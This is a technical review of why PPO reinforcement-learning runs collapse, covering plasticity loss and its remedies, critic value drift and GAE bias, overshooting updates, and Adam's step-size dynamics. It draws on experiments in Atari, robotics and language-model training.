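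A network can become worse at learning from new data even when the data are similar to what it has already seen. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO in ten rounds, each with 100 new mazes drawn from the same distribution. A network carried over from round to round eventually scored lower on its training mazes than one that started each round with new random weights.

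### From growing signals to dead features

Before 2024, the evidence for falling feature rank came mostly from algorithms that choose actions by predicting their values. Moalla and colleagues measured feature rank and capacity loss in PPO. They trained it on six Atari games and on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five random seeds per setting. For the robots, they tested both ReLU units and tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. They kept the learning rate constant and varied the number of passes over each batch, which changes how closely the network fits its current data.

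In every game and robot task, the weighted inputs to the last hidden layer, called pre-activations, grew during training. The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and unit type. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and in three of the four robot tasks. More passes per batch made the collapse happen earlier, but it also happened with fewer passes when training ran long enough.

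Capacity loss also rose, and in the policy network it rose steeply around the time the network's rank collapsed. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed, so a collapse of the critic's features can't explain that failure.

As the policy network's features deteriorate, more of its units die. If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, the output layer receives only zeros, so its output depends only on its constant terms and the policy gives the same action probabilities in every state. In these runs the probabilities were close to uniform, which is how dead features can produce an entropy explosion.

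PPO's clipping should prevent such drastic changes, but updates for other samples can still push a probability past its limit. Moalla and colleagues show with a small example why this gets worse as features die. Suppose only one feature is still alive, and its value is $\phi(x)$ in state $x$ and $\phi(y) = \alpha\,\phi(x)$ in state $y$. The policy chooses between two actions, and the output layer has one weight for each, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The probability of the first action depends on the difference between them:

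$$\pi(a_1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,\phi(s)\big)}.$$

Let $\phi(x) = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, and let both actions start with probability 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states, and the clip range is 0.2, so clipping should remove the incentive to raise its probability above 0.6. State $y$ reaches 0.6 first, when the probability in state $x$ is only about 0.53. Updates for $x$ continue, and because they change the same two weights, they also keep raising the probability in $y$. By the time $x$ reaches 0.6, the probability in $y$ is 0.77. This is 1.54 times its old value, well above the limit of 1.2, even though clipping worked as designed on every sample. If $\alpha$ is negative, an update that raises the action's probability in one state lowers it in the other.

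The experiments fit this account near the point of collapse. In Phoenix, ratios below the lower clip limit were much further below it when feature rank was very low, but showed no clear relation to rank when rank was healthy. On Atari, the change seemed to occur at single-digit ranks, so a moderate decline in rank doesn't mean that clipping has stopped working.

After the collapse, PPO also improved its own objective less and less on each new batch. Poor features weaken the limits on an update, and a bad update then damages the features further. The resulting network is so hard to train that it cannot recover.

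### What happens when the features are protected

Moalla and colleagues tested this explanation with a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO). It discourages the network's pre-activations from moving far from their values when the batch was collected:

$$L^{PFO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{old}}\Big[\sum_t \big\lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{old}(s_t) \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, and one version of the penalty also covers the earlier layers. The penalty acts on pre-activations because a dead unit's output would pass no gradient back. The researchers set the penalty's strength to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as PPO's objective, and did not tune it for performance.

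On Phoenix and another game, NameThisGame, PFO reduced pre-activations, dead units and capacity loss, and raised feature rank. Probability ratios stayed closer to their limits, and no run with PFO collapsed. This is good evidence that restraining changes in the features can prevent collapse. But PFO also restrains the policy, since the action probabilities are computed from those features. Its success could come from healthier features, from smaller policy changes or from both.

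Two other interventions show that a high rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding collapse. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, letting the policy and the critic share their hidden layers kept the rank low, though not extremely low, and performance held up. Clearing the Adam optimizer's running averages before each batch raised the rank on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse.

Sharing layers had the opposite effect in Gravitar, a game with rare rewards. The critic's features deteriorated, which made the policy's features deteriorate too. To test whether the rarity of rewards was responsible, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing layers became harmful there too.

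### Training for tens of millions of steps

Researchers often stop training PPO on simulated robots after about 3 million steps, but Dohare and colleagues continued for up to 100 million. On a four-legged robot walking on a floor with constant friction, PPO's average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode.

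Most of the network's units had become dormant, its feature rank had dropped, and its weights were still growing. Performance followed a similar course whether the floor's friction stayed constant or changed every 2 million steps, so the decline doesn't require a changing environment. PPO also got substantially worse on a hopping robot and a two-legged walker.

L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, reduced the decline. On the four-legged robot, only a strong penalty prevented the decline entirely, and it made the weights so small that the robot remained stuck with a mediocre policy. On the walker, some decline remained.

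Dohare and colleagues did better with continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units as training proceeds. It keeps a running score for each unit,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A low score means that the unit contributes little to the next layer. The method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a replacement does not immediately change the policy. New units are exempt from replacement for their first 10,000 updates, because their scores start at zero. At the rate used for the robots, this replaces about one of a layer's 256 units every 40 updates. Combined with mild L2 regularization, continual backpropagation kept improving the four-legged robot throughout the 50 million steps and prevented the decline on the other two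 robots.

Grieco and colleagues dispute this explanation. They repeated the changing-friction test, Slippery Ant, with 100 seeds and found that controlling the policy's standard deviation was enough to prevent collapse. They also found that the successful remedies kept the standard deviation from shrinking. When they turned off exploration and compared the final policies, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than L2 regularization, reversing the original ranking. Standard PPO with the matched standard deviation still equalled L2.

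They conclude that the standard deviation fully explains the benefit of these remedies. Their result weakens the case for plasticity loss on this benchmark, but it comes from a single robot task. A shrinking standard deviation can't explain the Atari runs, where the policy chooses from a list of actions and has no standard deviation.

### Which remedies suit PPO?

Many remedies come from algorithms that store past experience in a replay buffer, a large memory they can train on repeatedly. These algorithms can reset the whole network and relearn from the buffer. PPO discards its data, so after a full reset it would have to start training over.

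Juliani and Ash tested which remedies carry over. They changed the task between rounds by scrambling the positions of the input pixels, replacing the set of mazes, or adding new mazes to the old ones. They also used CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained PPO on unchanging robot tasks for 30 million steps.

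| Remedy | What it changes | Result with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the last layer | Replaces the output weights with random ones | Failed after all three kinds of maze change (Juliani and Ash) |
| Soft shrink and perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly after each step and adds small random ones | Among the best in the mazes and CoinRun (Juliani and Ash) |
| Regularization towards initial weights | Penalizes distance from the starting weights | Among the best in the mazes and CoinRun (Juliani and Ash) |
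| Layer normalization | Rescales the pre-activations in each layer | Restored training scores, but not always test scores (Juliani and Ash) |
| Weight clipping | Sets a maximum size for every weight | Prevented the decline in four robot tasks (Elsayed and colleagues) |

Soft shrink and perturb acts as a very slow, continuous reset. After each gradient step it computes

$$\theta_{new} = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\psi,$$

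where $\psi$ is a fresh set of random weights. Juliani and Ash used $\beta = 10^{-6}$ for the mazes and CoinRun. Without any gradients, about 37% of the original weights would remain after a million steps. Gradients can maintain the weights that matter, while unused ones slowly return to random values.

Regularization towards initial weights adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_{init}\rVert^2$ to the training objective, while ordinary L2 regularization pulls weights towards zero. Elsayed and colleagues object that both penalties pull on useful weights as well as useless ones, so the network has to keep relearning what the penalty erodes. Regularization towards initial weights nevertheless raised PPO's reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent keeps discovering new rooms, as did soft shrink and perturb.

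Weight clipping changes a weight only when it would pass a set limit. If a layer has $n$ inputs and its starting weights lie between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, clipping keeps them within $\kappa$ times that range. With 64 inputs and $\kappa = 2$, every weight stays between −0.25 and 0.25. In the four robot tasks, PPO's average performance over 30 runs gradually fell without clipping and kept improving with it. Clipping also kept successive policies closer together, so this experiment, like the one with PFO, doesn't show whether the improvement came from better plasticity or from smaller policy changes.

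The evidence on normalization is mixed. Juliani and Ash found that layer normalization alone did worse than no remedy on test mazes after the pixels were scrambled, but that combining it with soft shrink and perturb gave the best overall results. In a supervised image task, Dohare and colleagues found that a different method, online normalization, helped early but made plasticity loss worse later. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC, an algorithm with a replay buffer, on control tasks with noisy observations. Resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalization at every noise level they tested.

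Some remedies designed for other algorithms did poorly with PPO. Plasticity injection, which adds new trainable weights to the output layer, scored below untreated PPO after every kind of maze change. ReDo, which resets dormant units, did worse than untreated PPO when new mazes were added to the old ones. In a preliminary test by Dohare and colleagues, adding ReDo to L2 regularization gave worse results on the four-legged robot than L2 alone.

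The evidence therefore best supports soft shrink and perturb with layer normalization for a policy that must adapt to new tasks. For late collapse on one task, it better supports weight clipping and continual backpropagation, because the experiments on those methods reproduced the collapse. Nobody has compared all of these remedies under the same conditions.

### How much of the evidence is causal?

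Feature rank, dead units and weight size often change together as performance falls, but they aren't consistently related to performance. Juliani and Ash found that large weights and dead units were both associated with worse performance over successive rounds. When they used five measures together to predict training performance, dead units were no longer a significant predictor. Dead units were, however, the only significant predictor of test performance.

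Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased plasticity loss in their image task. But all three indicators (dead units, weights and feature rank) looked much the same as with ordinary training.

High curvature isn't a sufficient explanation either. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which periodic resets earned more reward than an optimizer designed to reduce curvature, although the optimizer reduced it very effectively and the resets left it much higher. They also consider it unclear whether dead units cause rank collapse or the reverse.

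Interventions are better evidence, but most of them change several things at once. Smaller weights may preserve plasticity, reduce the policy changes caused by each update, or affect exploration. Plasticity injection offers a cleaner test in principle. It freezes the old output layer $h_\theta$ and adds two identical copies of a new one, of which only the first can learn:

$$h(s) = h_{\theta}(s) + h_{\theta'_1}(s) - h_{\theta'_2}(s).$$

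The two copies cancel at first, so the predictions and the agent's behaviour stay the same. If performance then improves, the old network's limited ability to learn was probably the obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* stresses that such a test is needed because an agent can also fail by exploring too little. With PPO, however, injection made performance worse in the maze experiments, so it has not confirmed there that a limited ability to learn was the obstacle.

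The pattern also has clear exceptions. Moalla and colleagues saw feature rank decline without a performance collapse in at least two Atari games. Juliani and Ash ran PPO for longer on a single set of mazes and saw no collapse. Elsayed and colleagues left some robot tasks out of their comparison because ordinary PPO did not collapse on them.

Bordne and Biedenkapp found that, on average across tasks, resets helped SAC more as observation noise increased. But in the hardest noisy settings, diverging value predictions were the main cause of failure, ahead of gradual plasticity loss. On an easier task, noise helped preserve plasticity.

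The evidence is therefore strongest that plasticity loss keeps a collapsed network from recovering. It is less certain that plasticity loss helps start the collapse, because the best experiments also changed how far each update moved the policy.

### Is the same thing happening in language models?

Few studies have measured plasticity while training language models with reinforcement learning, and the results from small networks may not carry over. For example, the networks that Moalla and colleagues studied had no normalization layers, but language models normally have them. Dohare and colleagues expect their remedies to help little when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on only a few tasks, because plasticity loss builds up over many tasks.

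Work on related problems leaves this question open. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies GPT-like models that learn a long sequence of text tasks without reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examines why reinforcement learning can leave a model able to solve fewer problems. It attributes this mainly to interference, in which training on some problems makes the model worse at others. Because the model learns from its own answers, training mostly reinforces its ability to solve problems it could already solve.

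Researchers could test for plasticity loss more directly by training an early and a late checkpoint on the same new problems for the same number of steps. They would have to train both checkpoints on the same example answers. If each checkpoint learned from its own attempts, a late one with low entropy might learn slowly simply because its answers were too alike to provide a training signal.

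## Do drifting value estimates mislead the policy?

Drifting value estimates can mislead the policy when the critic's errors change which actions look best. Value drift here means that the critic's predictions move away from the returns the current policy earns, not that a model's goals change. Plasticity loss can cause this drift, because a critic that is slow to fit new targets falls behind a changing policy. A critic with plenty of plasticity can also be wrong, for example because it started with poor estimates or learns from poor targets.

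### How a good action gets a negative advantage

Suppose the walker has three steps left and chooses between a steady step and a lunge, each with probability 0.5. All the reward comes at the end, and it is 10 after a steady step and 4 after a lunge, which makes the walker stumble. So the true value of the starting state is 7.

Now suppose the critic overestimates the state just after a lunge, predicting 14 instead of 4. Critics usually learn partly from their own predictions for later states, so the error spreads to the starting state. The prediction there becomes 12, midway between 10 and 14. The one-step comparison $\delta_t$ then gives the wrong sign for both actions:

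| | Steady step | Lunge |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 4 |
| True advantage | +3 | −3 |
| Critic's prediction after the action | 10 | 14 |
| Estimated advantage | −2 | +2 |

If the next update raises the probability of a lunge to 0.7, the true value of the starting state falls to 5.8. The critic's prediction moves towards 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 14 = 12.8, so its overestimate grows from 5 points towards 7.

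This spiral can stop by itself if the critic learns faster than the policy changes. The next batches contain more lunges, each followed by a return of 4, and training on them lowers the critic's prediction of 14. Underestimates are harder to correct. If the critic undervalues the state after a steady step, the policy takes fewer steady steps, so the data that would correct the error become rare.

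### Trading bias against variance

Researchers call PPO's usual weighted sum of these comparisons generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The decay parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the one-step comparison remains. At 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the prediction for the current state.

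In the example, the step after a lunge has $\delta = 4 - 14 = -10$, so the lunge's estimated advantage is $2 - 10\lambda$ (with no discounting). At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, this is −7.5, against −2 for the steady step. Both are negative because the starting prediction is too high, but the steady step now correctly looks better. An error that shifts every action's advantage in a state by the same amount cancels out on average and only adds noise.

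The correction weakens if it comes late. If the critic kept predicting 14 until 20 steps after the lunge, the lunge's advantage would be −1.6, and the lunge would again look better than the steady step.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off between bias and variance in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Bias is the average error that remains however much data the program collects, and variance is how much the estimate changes from one batch to the next. At $\lambda = 1$, even a very poor critic adds no bias, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Below 1, the variance is usually lower, but an inaccurate critic can bias the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

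Episode length matters as much as $\lambda$. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound how much critic error enters the policy update. Without discounting, the relevant factor in the bound is $1 - \lambda^{H-1}$ for an episode of $H$ steps. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this factor is about 0.1 for three steps and almost exactly 1 for 1,000, so a setting that nearly removes the problem in a short episode offers little protection in a long one.

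Critic errors also do most damage to the early tokens of an answer. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that GAE puts excess weight on the longest available estimate near the end of an episode. With ten steps left and $\lambda = 0.95$, that estimate gets 63% of the weight. At the end of an answer, it consists mostly of real reward, so critic errors matter less there.

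### Long answers and a badly started critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve maths problems with long written reasoning. With ordinary PPO, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell as soon as training began. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

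Yuan and colleagues had followed the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network tends to give unfinished answers lower scores, so its predictions rise as the answer grows, and each new token appears to have improved the answer. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ these rises add about 0.2 to the advantage of an early token but only 0.045 to that of a token with five rises left. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in the advantages they measured and concluded that it pushed the model towards short answers.

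The critic's training targets also used $\lambda = 0.95$, which caused a further problem. The final reward's weight in an earlier token's target is roughly 0.95 raised to the number of tokens in between, or about 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens. The rest of the target comes mostly from the critic's own predictions, so the real outcome provides almost no direct correction for early tokens.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to pretrain the critic: they held the policy fixed, generated answers and trained the critic on the actual rewards before any policy update. The other was to use separate decay parameters, 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME problems was as follows:

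| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with both remedies | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

With 16,000 tokens, the full method reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, is between runs with different context lengths.

There is strong evidence that pretraining the critic helps, since answers no longer collapsed in length once it had been aligned with the starting policy. The case for separate decay parameters is less clear. The run without them matches a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks on AIME accuracy and two other scores. If they are the same run, the gain from 29.4% to 41.9% came from less noisy policy updates, since the critic's targets were already free of decay.

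*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, further supports both remedies. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 11 without critic pretraining and 33 without separate decay parameters. The method also raised the policy's $\lambda$ with answer length, to 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without that adjustment, the score was 45.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any critic at any $\lambda$ without extra bias. This claim contradicts the 2015 analysis and is true only at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the shorter-range estimates still contain the critic's predictions for later states, and Yuan and colleagues' proof removes only the prediction for the current state.

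These experiments show that a bad critic can ruin a PPO run. But the failure began at the start of training, so they don't show that a critic which has worked well for a long time will drift and cause a late collapse.

### Does the critic fall behind?

Researchers usually check the critic with explained variance,

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the actual return and $V$ the prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the predictions increases the variance. The measure ignores constant errors, so a critic that is 5 points too high everywhere can still score 1.

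In several language-model runs, the critic is worst early and then improves. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measured the critic's explained variance on held-out attempts while PPO trained models to use tools. Explained variance passed 0.60 after about 100 to 150 steps and ended at 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

A higher learning rate can help the critic keep up with the policy. *T1* (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to +0.11. Su and colleagues derive a bound with a term that grows with the square of the policy's learning rate relative to the critic's. Their conditions are sufficient to control the errors, so violating them does not prove that training will diverge.

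In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether value errors harm the policy by adding random noise to a trained critic in FrozenLake, a grid game. The policy got steadily worse as the noise grew, and collapsed completely when the noise's standard deviation reached 10, about 20 times the typical state value. They used $\lambda = 1$, so independent noise would not bias the average update, but it can still ruin training by obscuring the difference between success and failure. The noise was extreme, though, and real drift is usually systematic rather than random.

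EVPO uses the critic when explained variance is above a threshold and GRPO's group average otherwise. Runs with a threshold above zero relied on the critic less. They progressed normally at first but collapsed later, which suggests that a reasonably accurate critic can help prevent late collapse. In FrozenLake, critic quality also fell temporarily at about step 80, when learning stalled, but the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other.

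Even a persistently inaccurate critic need not stop progress. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values by letting a maths model finish the same partial answer many times. The chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points in an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. They trace this partly to the training loss. When every token has the same final reward $R$ as its target, the average squared error over $T$ tokens splits into

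$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The last term penalizes any variation within the answer.

PPO nevertheless raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 42.8% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, so the flat critic served as a crude baseline that added no bias, much like GRPO's average. Training the critic at only three well-separated points per answer made its predictions more accurate and produced a better policy, so the flatness had still limited how much the policy improved.

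### A critic that reversed the ranking

The closest look at a critic near a late collapse comes from a simulated auction. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained a bidder against a rival who always bid 5. Lower bids lost and cost nothing, while higher bids won but cost more the higher they were. The bidder learned with a simple actor-critic method that used one-step advantages, equivalent to $\lambda = 0$. At one learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there.

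At a checkpoint near the collapse in a repeat of one run, the true value was about 10 for a bid just below 5 and about 15 for one just above it, but the critic's predictions implied about 0 and −5. Every update based on those predictions favoured losing bids, and a policy that always loses stops collecting the data that could correct the critic.

This is the same mechanism as in the lunge example, but with underestimates instead of an overestimate. However, the result comes from one checkpoint of one run, which did not use PPO. PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ would have used much more of the real reward in these five-step episodes.

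### Sudden divergence and gradual plasticity loss

In their noisy control experiments, Bordne and Biedenkapp separate two ways a critic can fail. They trained SAC on three tasks for a million steps, with five seeds per setting. They tracked plasticity and the critic's largest predictions, which rise sharply if its estimates diverge.

When a four-legged robot was learning to run under strong observation noise, ordinary SAC's largest value predictions exploded and training did not recover. With the same noise on a humanoid walking task, the predictions did not explode comparably. The researchers conclude that divergence causes catastrophic failure, while plasticity loss alone tends to cause gradual decline. Layer normalization mainly prevented divergence and still allowed some plasticity loss, while periodic resets limited both.

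The two failures overlap because fitting extremely large targets can destroy plasticity. Most of the failed runs with the four-legged robot had also lost nearly all their plasticity.

The study has limited bearing on PPO. SAC's critic predicts the return of each action and learns from its replay buffer, using its own predictions as targets. SAC trains the policy to prefer actions with high predictions, so overestimating an action's return directly makes the policy favor it. PPO trains on fresh data, and its advantages include more of the real rewards, which should make runaway overestimation less likely. Plasticity also fell most early in SAC training, so the study offers little evidence about late collapse. Its method would still work for PPO, since anyone training PPO can log the critic's largest predictions and test its plasticity.

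### Collapse with a healthy critic, or with none

In the Phoenix runs, the policy failed while the critic's feature rank was still high. Similarly, in most of the tasks that Moalla and colleagues studied, the critic's rank deteriorated only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer. A high rank doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, but this order of events suggests that the critic's problems often result from the policy's collapse. When a policy suddenly starts failing, its returns become very different, and even a good critic needs time to adjust.

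Policies can collapse without a critic, so drifting value estimates aren't necessary for collapse. Language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic, can collapse. In the auction, Kumar and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, without any baseline. At one learning rate, all three runs improved briefly and then fell to almost zero reward. Limiting the size of the updates kept REINFORCE's reward high in every run, while some actor-critic runs still collapsed late.

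Critic error can therefore cause collapse on its own under particular conditions. If $\lambda$ is low relative to the episode length and the critic's errors persistently reverse the ranking of actions, the average update makes the policy worse, and collecting more data does not help. If the errors are large enough to dominate the returns, updates can become mostly noise even at $\lambda = 1$. Smaller errors that preserve the ranking usually just slow learning. One way to test for critic error is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, retrain the critic on actual returns while holding the policy fixed, and then resume training. If the policy still collapses while the critic stays accurate, critic error is not the cause.

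## When do the updates themselves break the policy?

An update can break the policy when it moves the policy further than the data can support, even if the critic is accurate. Training a language model adds another danger because one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

### Estimates that hold only near the old policy

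Suppose the walker has two strides left and makes each one long with probability $p$. It earns 10 for two short strides and 12 for one of each, but two long strides make it fall and earn nothing. Its true return is

$$10(1-p)^2 + 12\cdot 2p(1-p) = 10 + 4p - 14p^2.$$

If the old policy has $p = 0.1$, the data correctly indicate that a slightly higher $p$ would be better. But PPO's objective, without clipping, weights each situation by how often the old policy met it. It therefore extends the initial improvement in a straight line, while the true return soon bends downwards:

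| New probability of a long stride | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.26 | 10.26 |
| 0.12 | 10.28 | 10.28 |
| 0.20 | 10.38 | 10.24 |
| 0.50 | 10.74 | 8.50 |

The old policy fell in 1% of episodes, and a policy with $p = 0.5$ falls in 25%. The estimate doesn't reflect this increase, even though its advantages are exact. A real batch can be more misleading, because 50 episodes have a 61% chance of containing no falls, which makes long strides look better than they are. A clip range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise $p$ past 0.12, where the policy is still improving. An update that overshoots to $p = 0.20$ makes the policy slightly worse than it was before.

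Some bad updates are hard to reverse. In the auction that Kumar and colleagues studied, a single update that pushes bids below the rival's leaves few winning bids to learn from. Their remedy divides each update by the size of the gradient, so that the weights always move about the same distance. This can't correct an update that points the wrong way, and a small change in the weights can still change the action probabilities a lot.

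### Committing to the nearer goal

A large update can also do harm by making the policy too certain too soon. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, using a small two-dimensional world. The agent starts near the bottom of a square. A nearby goal is worth 1 point, a goal in the far corner is worth 10, and each move subtracts 0.01. In the version with a fixed list of actions, the agent can move in eight directions or stay put. Going straight to the near goal earns about 0.9 points, and going straight to the far one earns about 9.8.

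The researchers trained agents with REINFORCE, using 800 random step sizes between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{4}$. Each run had up to 2,000 updates of 50 episodes each to find a near-optimal policy. Runs with step sizes somewhat below the best one were slow but usually succeeded. Above the best step size, training time rose steeply and many runs never found a good policy, which is the "cliff" in the paper's title.

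Larger steps also made entropy fall faster, and the runs that failed got stuck with low entropy. Successful and failed runs both had sudden drops in return, but the policy could recover if it was still exploring. Jordan and colleagues therefore blame the failures more on early certainty than on overshooting. An agent that happens to find the near goal first and quickly becomes almost certain to go there rarely sees the far one.

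Their argument also applies to methods that guarantee improvement at every step. Always choosing an action that is better than the policy's average improves the policy, but the agent then stops trying other actions, so a sequence of guaranteed improvements can end at the near goal.

The evidence that low entropy causes the failures is mostly correlational, and a policy that has settled on the wrong goal will have low entropy whatever the cause. Jordan and colleagues also don't explain why neural-network policies sometimes failed even with small steps. Most of these failures are plateaus, though some runs found a near-optimal policy and then got worse as training continued. The experiments weren't designed to explain those declines.

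PPO showed a similar cliff, both in the small world and on a four-legged robot, which was trained 20 times at each step size for 100 million steps. Above the best step size, the robot's final return fell and its policy's standard deviation shrank. At the largest step sizes, the standard deviation grew again while returns kept falling, probably because training diverged. So too large a step size can reduce exploration or, at the extreme, increase it.

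### Adam and sudden jumps in the gradient

The learning rate doesn't fix how far the weights move, because Adam rescales each update. For each weight, it keeps one running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2.$$

It then corrects both averages for starting at zero and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 gradients and $v$ roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 and the weight moves by the learning rate.

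Trouble comes when the gradient suddenly grows, because $m$ catches up long before $v$ does. PPO invites such jumps, since every new batch gives Adam a new problem. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, work out what happens if a steady gradient becomes $k$ times larger and stays there. After $n$ further updates, the size of the step relative to the learning rate is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{\,n} + k(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}.$$

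After a very large jump, the first step is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the intended size, and the steps peak at about 6.6 times the intended size after 12 updates. After a tenfold jump, the steps peak at 5.2 times the intended size and are still three times the intended size after 100 updates.

In 2023, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed remedying PPO's collapse in long runs by setting the two averaging rates equal. Both averages then weight past gradients the same way. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ never exceeds 1, however abruptly the gradient grows.

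Later tests give the remedy limited support. Ellis and colleagues found no significant benefit from it over ordinary Adam in Craftax-Classic, a survival game, or in Atari games, but they trained for standard lengths and weren't testing for late collapse. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a small project, reports a late collapse in a racing game. PPO's average score reached 800 and held until about 600,000 steps, when it suddenly became unstable. With both rates at 0.99, the agent reached 700 in under 100,000 steps but then also collapsed quickly.

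Setting Adam's two decay rates equal also shrinks the step when gradients keep growing because the policy's standard deviation is shrinking. Grieco and colleagues expect this only to make the collapse less severe. Using Adam isn't enough by itself to make a long run fail, since Elsayed and colleagues still used it when weight clipping prevented PPO's decline.

#### Resetting the clock

Ellis and colleagues keep the usual rates and instead reset the update count that Adam uses to correct for its averages starting at zero. Late in training, the count is so high that the correction does nothing. Their method, Adam-Rel, sets the count back to zero for every new batch but keeps both averages. The correction then multiplies the first step by about 0.32, which exactly cancels the overshoot from a very large jump.

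PPO with Adam-Rel did better than PPO with ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for ordinary Adam. It also did better in Craftax-Classic over a billion steps, including on two of the hardest achievements. Resetting Adam's moving averages of past gradients as well as its step count made PPO much worse, so the old gradients still carry useful information.

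It is less clear that the method works by preventing overshoot. In Craftax-Classic, the gradient rose by only about 29% on average when a new batch arrived, and then fell. By the formula above, even a lasting 29% rise would make steps at most 27% too large. Without a jump, resetting the clock shrinks the steps to 32% of their normal size at first and about 15% by the tenth update. PPO often makes only 16 updates per batch, so much of the benefit may come from a lower effective learning rate. Still, the average could hide a few very large jumps, and a single one might be enough to cause a sudden collapse.

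As further protection, many implementations limit the overall size of the gradient before Adam receives it, and many enlarge the small constant in Adam's denominator, which matters when earlier gradients were tiny. Clipping PPO's objective protects less against Adam's updates, because Adam's running average of past gradients keeps moving the weights after the clipped gradient has dropped to zero.

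### Plateaus from steps that are too large

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traces some of PPO's plateaus to steps that are too large for the amount of data. It treats each round of collecting a batch and updating the policy on it as a single step of noisy optimization. The size of the step is how far the policy moves, and the noise is the difference between what the batch favours and what would improve the policy. Early in training, the improvements are large enough to stand out from the noise, but later they are small and the batch becomes a poor guide to them.

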